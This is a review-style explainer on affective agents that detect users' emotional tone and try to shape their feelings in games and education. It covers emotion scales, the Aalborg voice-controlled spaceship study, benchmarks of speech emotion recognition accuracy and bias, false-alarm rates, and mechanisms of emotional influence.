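# Agents That Respond to a User's Emotional Tone: Shaping Feelings in Entertainment and Education, and the Risks

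## What does it mean for an agent to shape a user's feelings?

An affective agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot's body, that detects signs of what a person feels and changes its behaviour or its display of emotion in response. Suppose a player's voice tightens as she talks to her companion in a horror game, and the character starts to stammer and glance over its shoulder. Or suppose a ten-year-old snaps at a mathematics program that he has already done this problem, and the program answers in a slow, even voice and gives him a different one. Both programs responded to how the person spoke as well as to the words.

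Some designers want to use such displays to deliberately move people from one feeling to another, for fun or for learning. People discussing this idea can easily confuse three claims: that a player enjoys having a nervous companion, that the companion makes her more frightened than she would otherwise be, and that the extra fright does her good or harm. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. A pupil can like a patient tutor and stay just as irritated, or calm down without learning anything.

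### Describing a feeling

Affect is what a person feels at a given moment, whether a flash of anger or a low mood that lasts all day. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, the psychologist James Russell (2003) called its simplest form core affect and compared it to felt body temperature. A person can notice it at any time, and it is there before she can name it or knows its cause. Russell described it as a point moving on a map with two axes, one from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleep to frenetic excitement. A mood, on his account, is a long stretch of core affect that is not about anything specific. An emotion such as anger begins when the person attributes the feeling to something. The cause matters to a tutor because a pupil who is cross about fractions and a pupil who slept badly may sound the same, but an easier problem probably helps only the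 first.

Researchers often add a third axis, dominance, to valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, arousal is how energetic it is, and dominance is how much in control the person feels. The scales grew out of 1950s research on the meaning of words. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) recounts that people rated words between pairs of opposites, and that evaluation, activity and potency accounted for much of the variation. Mehrabian (1996), in *Pleasure-Arousal-Dominance*, argued that two scales are too few to distinguish fear, anger and sadness.

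*Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), a paper on the emotions in images, gives contentment a valence of 0.75, an arousal of 0.22 and a dominance of 0.56. Contentment is therefore pleasant, a little above the midpoint in energy and fairly high in control. Sadness, at −0.90, −0.42 and −0.67, is low on all three scales. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and energetic, so they are close together on a map of only valence and arousal. Dominance separates them, because Mehrabian lists anger with the feelings of being in control, and fear with the feelings of being at the mercy of a situation or of other people. An agent that estimated only valence and arousal could mistake a frightened player for an angry one.

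These positions come from human ratings. In Mehrabian's procedure, described in *Incorporating Emotions and Personality in Artificial Intelligence Software*, 20 to 50 people rate a feeling independently, and the average becomes its position. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025) contains human ratings on the same three scales for more than 55,000 English words and phrases. The numbers therefore reflect how people in general understand the word "sadness", and one person's sadness on a particular afternoon may be much more restless than the average. The scales also don't fully account for people's emotional responses. In an early test on everyday settings that Mehrabian reports, valence explained 27 percent of the variance in those responses, arousal 23 percent and dominance 14 percent, leaving more than a third unexplained.

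### Showing and feeling

In the 1995 technical report *Affective Computing*, Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Laboratory, distinguished three things that people often mix up when they talk about emotion. Picard used "emotional state" for the condition a person is in, "emotional experience" for what the person consciously perceives of it, and "emotional expression" for what the person reveals, voluntarily or not. Nobody else can observe the state directly, so a program that "reads emotions" detects the expression and guesses the state and the experience from it.

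An agent's emotional expression is any display that people read as emotion, such as words, tone of voice, a facial expression, a way of moving or an emoji. The display need not look human. *Designing Emotionally Sentient Agents*, a 2018 review by Daniel McDuff and Mary Czerwinski, gives the example of R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot, which conveys a wide range of emotion through colours and sounds.

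In 1995, Picard doubted that electronic computers would have feelings, though she was willing to bet that they would someday feign them better than people do. McDuff and Czerwinski wrote that agents and robots will never have the emotions they project. Questions about the user don't depend on who is right, because a display can affect a person whether or not there is a feeling behind it. Russell describes a woman who is frightened by the film *Aliens* although she knows she is in no danger, and who would pay to see it again. However, what a person believes about the agent's sincerity may well change the effect.

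### From one feeling to another

An affect transition is a change in a person from one affective state to another, such as from frustration to curiosity. People go through them all day without any help from software. Picard sketched a simple model with three states: interest, joy and distress. At any moment the person is in one of them, and either stays there or moves to another with a certain probability. One would expect, for instance, that

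P(joy next | interest now) > P(joy next | distress now),

which means that an interested person is more likely than a distressed one to become joyful next. The program never sees the states themselves. It has only observations that depend on them, such as the inflection of the voice, and it works back to the sequence of states that best explains what it heard. Picard suggested training such models on the individual, with separate versions for home and for work. That avoids having to find one pattern of expression that holds for everybody.

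Her model follows a person's feelings without directing them. A customised affect transition is a change in feeling that an agent tries to bring about, fitted to the individual user. The term adapts a suggestion in *Speech Command + Speech Emotion* (Aslan, Merritt and colleagues, 2025) that such transitions could be useful in entertainment and education. A horror film is meant to frighten, but everyone in the cinema sees the same scenes. To produce a customised transition, an agent needs an estimate of what this particular user feels now and a plan for changing it.

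People already act to change their own feelings. Russell calls this affect regulation, meaning action aimed directly at altering core affect, and drinking a strong coffee before a dull meeting would count. The coffee drinker knows she is trying to change how she feels, but the user of an affective agent may not know that the agent is influencing her. Russell stresses that people have no direct access to the causes of their core affect and can feel it shift without knowing why. A user could fail to notice that an agent had calmed her, or credit it with a better mood that came from eating lunch. Asking users whether an agent changed how they felt is therefore a weak test of whether it did.

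### The affective loop

The affective loop is a repeating cycle in which an agent senses the user's affect, chooses a response, expresses it, and senses the result. The computer piano teacher that Picard imagined in 1995 is a good example.

The first step is sensing. The piano teacher notices the pupil's timing, phrasing and face, and perhaps other bodily signs. A voice agent senses emotion through speech emotion recognition, software that estimates affect from the sound of speech. The software may output a label such as "angry" or values for valence, arousal and dominance.

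The agent then has to choose a response. If the pupil is pleased and playing well, Picard's teacher moves on to something harder. If the pupil is frustrated and making many mistakes, it slows down and encourages them. Distress without mistakes is harder to interpret. The pupil might be playing a moving requiem, or a piano key might be stuck, so the program may need to ask for more information. The same detected emotion can call for different responses, and choosing among them requires knowledge of the situation that no emotion detector supplies.

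The third step, expression, turns the choice into something the pupil can hear or see, perhaps a gentler sentence or a slower voice. Some systems also change the task. McDuff and Czerwinski mention *Nevermind*, a computer game whose difficulty changes with the player's emotions. Expression can also happen without sensing, in which case the agent has no loop. The disk icon on the Macintosh computers of Picard's day smiled when the user put a disk in, whatever the user's mood.

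The agent then senses again to check whether the frustration has gone down. Without this check, it can keep repeating kind words to a pupil who finds them maddening. But the agent can judge only by the pupil's expression. Picard remarks that frustration usually comes before quitting, so a pupil who has gone quiet may have calmed down or given up.

### Mirroring, soothing and aiming at a target

The stammering companion and the even-voiced tutor are doing different jobs, although an advertisement could describe both as "responding to your emotions".

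A companion that mirrors the player acts tense when the player sounds tense. Matching a person's choice of words is a similar technique, which McDuff and Czerwinski call perhaps one of the simplest ways to design an agent that bonds with someone. But a designer who decides only that the agent should mirror the user has not decided how the user should end up feeling. A tense companion might make a tense player feel less alone, or it might make her more tense.

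The tutor soothes the user, moving them from distress towards feelings that are less unpleasant and usually less energetic. Picard and her group at MIT built an early system of this kind, which responded to a user's frustration and appeared to ease it.

A target is more general, since the designer can set it anywhere on the scales, including the unpleasant parts. Training simulations for soldiers and medical staff use agents to cause fear, because the real setting will be frightening. In teaching, the target is often interest. Barry Kort, a volunteer at the Boston Museum of Science whom Picard quotes, said that he tried to maximise intrigue and minimise anxiety in the children he worked with. For an anxious child that goal looks much like soothing, but a bored child needs more energy, and a soothing voice would have the opposite effect.

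An agent's emotional display does not always reveal the aim behind it. A game companion that stammers nervously may be mirroring the player's nerves, or the designer may have it panic whenever the player gets too comfortable, in order to move the player toward a target feeling. These aims also need different tests. Mirroring works if the agent's display matches the user's feeling, regardless of how the user feels afterward, while soothing or pursuing any other target works only if the user ends up feeling as intended.

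### A short history

People talked to programs about their feelings before there was a field that studied such programs. Eliza, a chat program from the 1960s, played a psychotherapist even though it had very little understanding of language. The field got its name from Picard's 1995 report, which defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, changed the last part to "deliberately influences". The added word matters because Picard had already observed that computers, like all media, influence emotions anyway. She wrote that the open questions were how deliberately, how directly and for what purpose. When a student asked her whether the subject was better left alone, she answered that malicious manipulation was the worst that could come of recognising and inducing emotion, and that cinema, music, marketing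 and politics already manipulated emotion for good and bad ends. Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, traced part of her own interest to a newspaper article about Manfred Clynes, who invented a machine that measured emotion from the way a finger pressed a button.

Other researchers worked on believable characters, whose displays of emotion are convincing enough for an audience to treat them as alive, some of which were used in training simulations. Others built pedagogical agents, on-screen, spoken or robotic characters that teach or learn alongside a student. In 2007 Picard, Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser published work towards a version of the tutoring program AutoTutor that would respond to students' emotions. In 2018 McDuff and Czerwinski wrote that most agents with any emotional ability were still confined to constrained experiments, that assistants such as Siri mostly lacked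 it, and that a realistic tone of voice required thousands of lines of recorded dialogue. They thought that generating speech with machine learning might eventually reduce the need for such recordings. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce replies, made fluent conversation possible. Some now take in speech directly and answer aloud in a voice that varies with the conversation. A developer can also give a model a temperament with a few written instructions. Companies have used such models to build companion apps, chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant.

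## What happened when an agent answered the tone of a spoken command?

The suggestion that agents could change people's feelings in customised ways comes from a small experiment with two cartoon spaceships. Aslan and colleagues at Aalborg University in Denmark let people steer both ships at once by voice. One ship changed its speed, path and emoji in response to the speaker's tone, and the other did not. People found the first ship more exciting and felt less in control of it.

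### From a voice to a movement

The screen looked like an old video game, with a red circle at one end, a blue square at the other and two ships that could only travel between them. The design borrowed from "Put That There", a 1980 demonstration in which Richard Bolt combined spoken commands with pointing to move shapes on a screen. The Aalborg version replaced pointing with tone of voice. The user's words set the ship's destination, and their tone affected how it got there.

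To give a command, the user holds down the mouse button, speaks and lets go. The program passes the recording to two models. The first, a speech recogniser called Whisper, turns the speech into text. The program searches the text for six words: red, blue, left, right, circle and square. The destination is the same whether the user says "red" as part of a compliment or an insult.

The second model recognizes emotion in speech. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained it on podcast recordings to output values for valence, arousal and dominance (*Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, 2022).

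The standard agent, the ship that ignored tone, used only the destination. It flew straight there at a fixed speed and always showed a neutral emoji. The affective agent used the destination and the three values. Higher arousal made it start with more force and fly faster, while valence and dominance made it veer slightly up or down. Valence and arousal also determined which of 22 emojis it showed. If someone called out "Move to the red circle, go go go!", the affective agent could speed off with a playful face while the standard agent flew at its usual, slower speed.

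The team had already used these emojis to decorate voice messages in *Speejis* (Aslan, Griggio and colleagues, 2025). The emojis' positions come from *Classification of 74 facial emoji's emotional states on the valence-arousal axes* (Kutsuzawa, Umemura and colleagues, 2022), in which 1,082 people rated faces on nine-point scales. They did not rate dominance, the scale that separates fear from anger, so a frightened voice and an angry one could put the same face on the ship, although the ship's path might differ.

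The prototype could sense a user's tone and display emotion, but it had no plan for moving the user toward a particular feeling. It came closest to mirroring, since an energetic voice produced an energetic ship. Even that was unclear to users, one of whom could not tell whether the ship was mimicking them or reacting to them. The researchers also did not adapt the rules to each person.

### Exciting and harder to control

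The team recruited 14 people on its own campus, ten staff members and four students, aged 24 to 46. The researchers told them that both ships would follow commands but only one would also respond to how they spoke, and that they could try cheering it up or insulting it. The researchers did not explain how tone affected the ship's movement. Participants sent the ships back and forth for as long as they wanted, then rated each one.

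In the main questionnaire, people place a product between pairs of opposites, such as attractive and unattractive. Scores run from −3 to +3, and the *User Experience Questionnaire Handbook* (Schrepp, 2023) classifies scores between −0.8 and 0.8 as neutral. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two agents were really alike, corrected for the number of tests.

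| Scale | What it asks | Affective agent | Standard agent | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Is it exciting and motivating to use? | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.039 |
| Dependability | Does the user feel in control? | −0.46 | 1.4 | 0.003 |
| Perspicuity | Is it easy to learn? | −0.1 | 1.7 | 0.004 |
| Efficiency | Can users do the task without needless effort? | 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Attractiveness | Do users like it overall? | 1.95 | 1.7 | 1.00 |

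The differences in stimulation, dependability and perspicuity are statistically significant. By Schrepp's criteria, people were neutral about how controllable and learnable the affective agent was, and positive about the standard agent on both counts. Overall, they liked the two about equally, so any claim that they enjoyed the affective agent more has to rest on ratings of excitement.

The affective agent's low score for control somewhat surprised the researchers. Both ships reached their destinations equally reliably, and users could make the affective agent arrive sooner by speaking with more energy. In the interviews, people explained that they could predict the standard agent, and one said there was "never any doubt about what it would do".

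Participants also disagreed more about the affective agent than the standard one. Schrepp takes a standard deviation above 1.01 to indicate low agreement. Ratings of the affective agent exceeded that on all five scales, while ratings of the standard agent did so only on stimulation. With 14 participants, a few very high or low ratings could noticeably shift an average.

In a second questionnaire, people rated how intelligent each agent seemed, and the averages were almost identical, at 3.34 and 3.38 out of 5. Ratings on individual items differed more, with the affective agent rated as more foolish and less responsible, but also more intelligent.

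It is hard to know how much of the excitement came from the response to tone. Participants knew that one ship had a special ability, and the researchers had invited them to play with it. That ship also had a changing face and a varied path, which would make it livelier to watch even if it did not respond to voices. A third ship with randomly chosen faces and paths would have helped to separate the effect of the response to tone from the effect of the added variety.

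The technique's novelty may also have affected the ratings, raising the score for excitement and lowering the scores for control and ease of learning. Aslan and colleagues accept that more practice might have changed the ratings. They left out the questionnaire's novelty scale because the technique was so obviously new. Schrepp advises collecting ratings of a new version only after users are familiar with it, since the change itself can irritate them.

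The group had also found a trade-off between excitement and control in its work on voice messages. In *Speejis*, Aslan and colleagues asked 12 people to compare messages with and without automatic emojis and coloured sound waves. Stimulation was 1.9 with the additions and −0.1 without them, while dependability was 0.6 with them and 1.3 without. Ease of learning was 1.5 in both cases. Perhaps people learn to read emotional decorations more easily than they learn to steer a machine that changes its behaviour with their tone. But the two studies were small and their tasks differed greatly.

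### Caring about a spaceship

People paid most of their attention to the affective agent, and one participant said they hadn't even looked at the other ship. Another wanted the agent to look happy, not sad. A third compared it to a Tamagotchi, the electronic toy pet. Participants knew they were talking to a simple program, but some still cared which face it showed.

Not all the reactions were affectionate. One participant thought the ship overreacted by looking afraid when "it wasn't that bad what I was saying". Another interpreted its behaviour as defiance. Aslan and colleagues conclude that such an agent can strengthen negative engagement as well as positive. They add that designers could use tone to evoke a sense of creepiness or self-doubt, which might be useful in a game.

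The nearest thing to an affect transition in the interviews came when a participant faked laughter while giving a command. The ship reacted with what looked like shock, and the participant then laughed for real. The ship's reaction seems to have amused this person, but nobody had set amusement as the target, and one laugh is little evidence of whether an agent could produce the same change on purpose in somebody else.

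Based on the ratings and interviews, Aslan and colleagues propose that future agents could use their ability to stimulate, engage and connect with users to bring about customised changes in users' emotional states. The researchers did not measure how participants felt before or after steering the ships, and the stimulation score is no substitute because it reflects how participants judged the agent.

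Measuring mood before and after would not have shown which ship changed it, because both ships were on the screen at the same time. A participant might have become more cheerful because of either ship, or because shouting at a computer was fun. A proper test would need a separate session with each agent, a target feeling chosen in advance, and mood measurements before and after each session. To support the claim about education, it would also need a lesson, since participants here only had to learn how to steer.

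### Acting for the machine

People had to put on a voice to control the affective agent. One participant reported having to "force myself to speak in a certain way to get control", and another described an unfamiliar extra "layer of voice acting". Some experimented and found they gained control by adding "please", or by saying "faster" and "slower" in a voice that matched the word.

Once people know that an agent responds to their tone, they can act out emotions, so their tone is no longer a reliable sign of what they feel. One participant put on an angry voice and was entertained when the ship seemed to rush to finish its job. An agent built to soothe angry users would have tried to soothe someone who was having fun. This problem would remain even if the software identified every tone of voice perfectly.

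The clearest failure happened when a participant yelled "stop" and the affective agent sped up. "Stop" was not among the six words the program searched for, so it responded only to the tone, and high arousal in the voice meant more speed. The emotion model could not have corrected this error. Wagner and colleagues found that their models' estimates of valence drew partly on the words spoken, but that adding a transcript made estimates of arousal slightly worse. A shouted "stop" and a shouted "go" can be equally energetic, so an agent has to understand the command to tell them apart.

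The standard agent did not stop for anyone either, but people found this more acceptable, as though it were pretending not to have heard. The affective agent had shown that it was responding to them and then did the opposite of what they asked. Another participant wanted the ship to slow down and show a happy face when asked in a happy voice to go slowly. Aslan and colleagues advise designers that users will feel understood only when the agent's response fits both the words and the tone. They wrote that, in hindsight, they could have added commands for "stop", "slower" and "faster".

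They also suggest that designers think in terms of "joint control", in which the user accepts some independence in the agent, as people do when they work together. Several participants found the affective agent more human or more willing to collaborate because it seemed to have a will of its own. That quality is attractive in a game companion but would be less welcome in a car, which needs to obey when the driver shouts "stop".

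The spaceship prototype used hand-written rules and no large language model, but newer voice systems can respond to tone without such rules. *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of how well spoken role-playing holds up over long conversations, gave a model the same sentences in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices. Across the voices, the model's score for playing its persona varied by 5.6 points and its safety score by 4.5, but its score for emotion in its own speech varied by only 0.5. The spaceship always headed for the right destination, and users could see from its face that tone was having an effect. They might not notice the effect on this model, because its behaviour changed while it sounded much the same.

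Voice acting also takes effort. One participant said the affective agent could make people feel they always had to be "switched on". Others doubted they could perform as required. Aslan and colleagues describe this as a form of performance anxiety and a new accessibility problem. A person who is tired, shy or naturally flat in tone might get a worse response than a confident performer giving the same command.

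The Aalborg group looked at this more closely in a later experiment, *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025). They asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82 to say "It is time to get ready" in happy, sad, angry and calm voices, in Danish and English. Participants tried to hit a target on a map of valence and arousal. The experiment used the same emotion model as the spaceship. Teenagers called the task "awkward" or "like crossing a boundary". The older group more often described it as theatrical, and some found it fun.

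Acting skill seems to have mattered, as the one participant with acting experience outperformed the others on all four emotions. Several people laughed from embarrassment when they tried to sound angry, and the model classified the laughter as happiness. When someone hesitated and said nothing, the program defaulted to sad. Borre and colleagues concluded that such systems should adapt to the ways different people express emotion, so that users don't have to learn to perform for the software.

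Although the spaceship was meant to adapt to its users, they spent much of their effort adapting to it. Some objected in principle to having to say something in a particular emotional way to get a result, and felt that people should save that way of speaking for something other than machines. Aslan and colleagues ask who is controlling whom in such an exchange, and they close with a warning about profiling how people's emotions change.

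Game designers may be able to make the acting part of the fun. In a student project for summer 2026, TH Köln, a university in Cologne, proposed games in which an angry shout makes an attack stronger and calm speech helps a character sneak past enemies. Such a game would give players a reason to sound calm, and some might have to become calm to do so. One participant in the Danish acting study said they needed to be happy to sound happy. The Cologne project lists as an open question whether players find voice acting "empowering, awkward, playful, or exhausting".

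## How well can an agent tell what a user feels?

Developers usually train and test emotion recognition software on how a person comes across to others, which is easier to measure than what the person feels. Software that does well on these tests may still be poor at telling what the person feels.

### What voice, face and words give away

The sound of a voice, including its pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, is a better guide to arousal than to valence, for which words are often better. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained one model on the sound of podcast recordings and two on the transcripts. They scored each model on its agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For arousal in podcasts, the sound model scored 0.65 and the text models 0.32 and 0.31. For valence in a set of spoken monologues called MuSE, the text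 models scored 0.62 and 0.64 and the sound model 0.42.

An agent with a camera can detect facial movements, such as a furrowed brow or a raised corner of the mouth. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements alone are not a reliable guide to what someone feels. People furrow their brows in anger, but also when they are concentrating or facing the sun. Voice and text have the same weakness. A speaker may be loud because the room is noisy, and someone who says "I was terrified" may be calmly telling an old story.

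### Whose judgement the software learns

Recognition software learns from labelled examples, and the labels usually come from outside raters who say what emotion they perceive in a clip. A high test score then means that the model's labels match the raters'. Raters labelled the 151,654-segment podcast collection that El-Tawil and colleagues used, and the emotion model in the Aalborg spaceship learned from the same collection. If raters think a flat voice sounds bored, the model learns to label flat voices as bored, even when the speaker is content.

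The MuSE speakers had also rated their own feelings after each monologue, so El-Tawil and colleagues could compare those ratings with the ones from outside raters. The outside ratings of short segments showed no agreement with the speakers' own on arousal (−0.04) and moderate agreement on valence (0.30). The sound model scored 0.48 for arousal against the outside ratings but 0.03 against the speakers' own, and the best valence score against the speakers' ratings was about 0.35. More labels from outside raters would probably not help, because the raters missed much of what the speakers reported.

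Agreement was much higher in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. But the speakers rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they may have judged themselves as an audience would.

The models estimated valence much better when the subject mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate each sample's personal significance to the speaker from 1 to 5. At level 5, the same model's valence estimates scored 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP, but at the lowest levels on MuSE they scored close to zero. An agent may therefore judge the feelings of someone describing a divorce better than those of someone working through fractions.

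People also have trouble telling from text what its writer feels. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between participants' own labels and those of outside annotators averaged 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found that outside annotators struggled when choosing among 28 fine-grained emotions.

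### Naming an emotion from a voice

Some tests avoid relying on raters' guesses by telling speakers which emotion to perform. For *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had people read the same short script in several emotions, so that the words would not reveal the emotion. The researchers kept 280 clips in which a reviewer could hear the requested emotion. The software chose among seven labels, so random guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 44.3 percent of the time, a dedicated emotion service from Hume AI 38.0 percent, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 27.9 percent.

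The six systems tested labelled 45 percent of all clips neutral, though only a seventh were. They recognised just 15 percent of the fearful clips and labelled nearly half of them neutral. A horror-game companion that relied on such a system would usually miss a player's fear, even if the player acted it out for a microphone in a quiet room.

Models are much better at comparing the emotion in two voice clips than at naming the emotion in one. Hume AI's *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested both tasks. When models had to pick one of 48 emotions for a clip, the best was right 22.7 percent of the time, though many of the emotions were close in meaning and near misses counted as errors. When models had to pick which of two clips expressed a given emotion more strongly, the best was right 88.5 percent of the time. An agent might therefore do better by comparing a user's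 voice with an earlier recording of the same person than by labelling each sentence on its own.

Models also have trouble when tone and words disagree. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a soldier who records loving words for his parents before a suicide mission, in a voice that trembles with terror. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured such conflict by placing the words and the voice separately on the scales of valence, arousal and dominance and taking the distance between the two points:

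d = √[(V_words − V_voice)² + (A_words − A_voice)² + (D_words − D_voice)²]

Jing and Laban turned this distance into a probability of conflict. They found that a higher probability raised the odds of error in acted, conversational and spontaneous speech whenever the models were given the audio. Simpler classifiers trained on the same measurements did not have this problem. Jing and Laban suspect that it comes from how the large models combine the two signals.

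When a user's words and tone conflict, models often go by the words, so a pupil who says "fine" in an upset voice may well be recorded as fine. For *HumDial-EIBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded speakers saying sentences both in a tone that matched the words and in one that contradicted them, then gave models four possible answers. The model Qwen2.5-Omni scored 88 percent on matching Chinese clips and 22 percent on conflicting ones, slightly worse than guessing. The best scores on conflicting clips were 62 percent in English and 54 percent in Chinese.

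### A robot told to evoke an emotion

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) compared face and text analysis with people's own reports of their feelings during live conversation. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 talked twice, for about five minutes each time, with a humanoid robot that used an OpenAI language model.

The prompt had blanks for a topic, a role (friend, expert or psychologist) and an emotion to evoke. The model had to open with a question or comment on the topic, steer towards whatever was likely to trigger the emotion, and choose its words and tone accordingly. It had to continue until it judged that the user had felt the emotion or until five exchanges had passed, without ever naming the emotion. After each conversation, people reported what they had felt and which emotion they thought the robot was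 trying to evoke.

In the first round, the target emotions varied, with surprise and disgust the most common. The reported totals imply that at most 8 of the 20 people felt the intended emotion. In the second round, the target was happiness for everyone, and 12 of 20 reported feeling it. Nobody had reported happiness before the first conversation, so this looks like an affect transition, but the study didn't include conversations with a robot that had no target emotion, and the happiness conversation always came second, when people were used to the robot. A pleasant chat about a pet might have cheered them up even if the robot hadn't been trying to make them happy. On eight occasions, people thought the robot was trying to evoke fear or disgust when it was trying to evoke happiness.

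The face-reading software classified 25 of 40 expressions as disgust or anger, although people mostly reported happiness, calm or attention. When people reported attention, it labelled their expression as disgust in five of eight cases. Dragut and colleagues call this the "poker face" effect, in which people looked serious while they concentrated on talking to the robot and the software classified their seriousness as hostility. They think the laboratory setting probably made the effect stronger. For feelings that the software could label, its labels matched people's reports 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing.

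For the text analysis, a second prompt instructed the language model to name the user's most notable emotion from what the user had said. The model's answers matched the self-reports 45 percent of the time. It found 12 of the 14 cases of happiness but missed nearly all the cases of attention and calm. Answering "happiness" every time would have scored 35 percent, so reading the text gave a modest advantage. The model also confused the emotions in a user's story with what the user felt while telling it. It tended to classify people as feeling bad when they described an old fright, even if they ended the conversation at ease.

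Participants rated the robot's understanding of their emotions at 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second, so an agent can evidently seem understanding even when it misreads people more often than not. Participants also said they enjoyed talking to the robot (4.0) and, less strongly, that it had influenced their feelings (3.6).

### Following a feeling from turn to turn

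An agent designed to move someone from frustration to curiosity has to detect that change. In another part of HumDial-EIBench, 52 speakers acted out scripts in which a user's emotion shifted over three to five turns, and models had to pick the correct sequence of emotions from four options. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 88 percent of the time and GPT-4o-audio 83 percent, while freely available models ranged from 11 to 74 percent. These are the best tracking results so far, but the speech was scripted, and models that rely so heavily on words may have inferred much of the answer from the wording.

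Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested tracking less directly in *EmoS*. A model takes in audio of a conversation and a candidate reply, then grades the reply from 1 to 4 for emotional intelligence. In the tracking part, a reply gets a 4 if it adjusts at once to a shift in the user's voice and a 1 if it ignores the shift. The researchers also trained their own model, also called EmoS, to do this grading.

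| Grader | Tracking, benchmark speech | Tracking, YouTube speech |
|---|---|---|
| EmoS | 80.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 59.0% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| Graduate students | 82.5% | not tested |
| Random answers | 27.8% | not tested |

EmoS came close to the students on the benchmark, but the benchmark and EmoS's training data were both synthetic speech. On real conversations from YouTube, its score fell by 21 points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues accept that some of the benchmark score may come from how similar the training and test data were.

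Many older datasets are even less suited to the question. When software forecasts an "emotion shift" in a conversation, it is often comparing one person's line with another's. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) found that only 27.8 percent of adjacent turns in the IEMOCAP test data came from the same speaker. The emotion label changed in 51 percent of cases when the speaker changed and in 22 percent when the same person kept talking. A model can do well on such data by predicting that two people feel differently, so a good score is weak evidence that it can tell whether one person has calmed down.

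### Who is more likely to be misread

There is little evidence on the effect of age. In the Danish acting experiment, Borre and colleagues found no significant difference between teenagers and adults over 55 in how close their voices came to the target emotion, in either language. The largest gap was for sadness in Danish, where teenagers were off by 0.29 on average and the older group by 0.37. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The emotion model was trained on English, but results were not consistently worse when people spoke Danish.

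How accurately an agent recognises a user's words depends partly on the user's accent. Ayllon and colleagues found that the ten best speech recognisers got between 4.4 and 7.0 percent of words wrong for native English speakers, and between 6.6 and 13.0 percent for speakers of second-language varieties such as Indian or Nigerian English. All ten also made more mistakes on excited or laughing speech than on angry or frightened speech. VocalAffectBench used only General American accents, so its scores may overstate how well the software works for people with other accents. People in different cultures also express emotion differently, and a test with one accent cannot measure how often that leads to errors.

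Researchers have described this problem for disabled and neurodivergent people more often than they have measured it. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reviews work suggesting that voice analysis may label autistic people's speech "monotonous", and that hiring software may mistake limited eye contact for low confidence. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf face-reading models performed inconsistently on neurodiverse children, so its developers combined two of them. Other studies exclude such users. Dragut and colleagues admitted only people with no known neurological disorder, with normal or corrected sight and hearing, and with at most mild speech difficulties. Their study therefore provides no evidence about people whose illness stiffens the face and might make them look expressionless all day.

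### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when the feeling it looks for is rare. In one set of tutoring data, students showed frustration in 8.6 percent of their turns. If a detector flagged 80 percent of the frustrated turns (its sensitivity) and left 90 percent of the other turns unflagged (its specificity), about 57 percent of its flags would be false alarms at that rate. The assumed sensitivity is generous, since the systems in VocalAffectBench recognised only 38 percent of the angry clips.

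In 1,000 turns, 86 are frustrated, and the detector flags about 69 of them. It also flags about 91 of the 914 turns that are not frustrated. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

P(frustrated | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.086) / (0.80 × 0.086 + 0.10 × 0.914) ≈ 0.43.

A tutor that consoled the student every time the detector signaled frustration would do so 160 times, and in 91 of those cases the student would not be frustrated. In some of them, the tutor would interrupt a student who was deep in thought. If it also switched to an easier problem, it would take away one the student could handle. It would also offer nothing in the 17 turns when the student was frustrated but the detector missed it.

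Catching every frustrated turn would raise the share of correct alarms to only 48 percent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 60 percent. Waiting for two alarms in a row would help if the errors were random, but a student who frowns when concentrating will set off the detector repeatedly. Dragut and colleagues suggest that when a person's serious face repeatedly doesn't match their cheerful words, the agent should ask how they are finding the conversation. If the agent has guessed wrong, the student then gets a short question instead of unwanted sympathy.

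The affective loop may not correct these mistakes. If the detector's errors are independent from one turn to the next, a student who was never frustrated has a 90 percent chance of being classified as not frustrated at the next reading, whatever the tutor says. About 82 of the 91 needless consolations would then appear to have worked, and a tutor that learned from its own results would learn to console more.

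## Why would an agent's display change what a person feels?

Even when a tutoring agent correctly detects that a pupil is frustrated, its response still has to change how he feels. Researchers have proposed four main ways a kind sentence in a slow voice might do this.

| Route | How a display changes a feeling | A prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | The user takes on the feeling that the agent displays | A smile cheers people up whatever has just happened |
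| Inference | The user works out from the display how the agent judges the situation | The same smile can please or annoy, depending on what it follows |
| Feeling understood | The user sees that the agent has grasped what they feel | A sad reply can help a sad person more than a cheerful one |
| Social habit | The user treats the machine by the rules they use for people | A display works about as well from a known machine as from a person |

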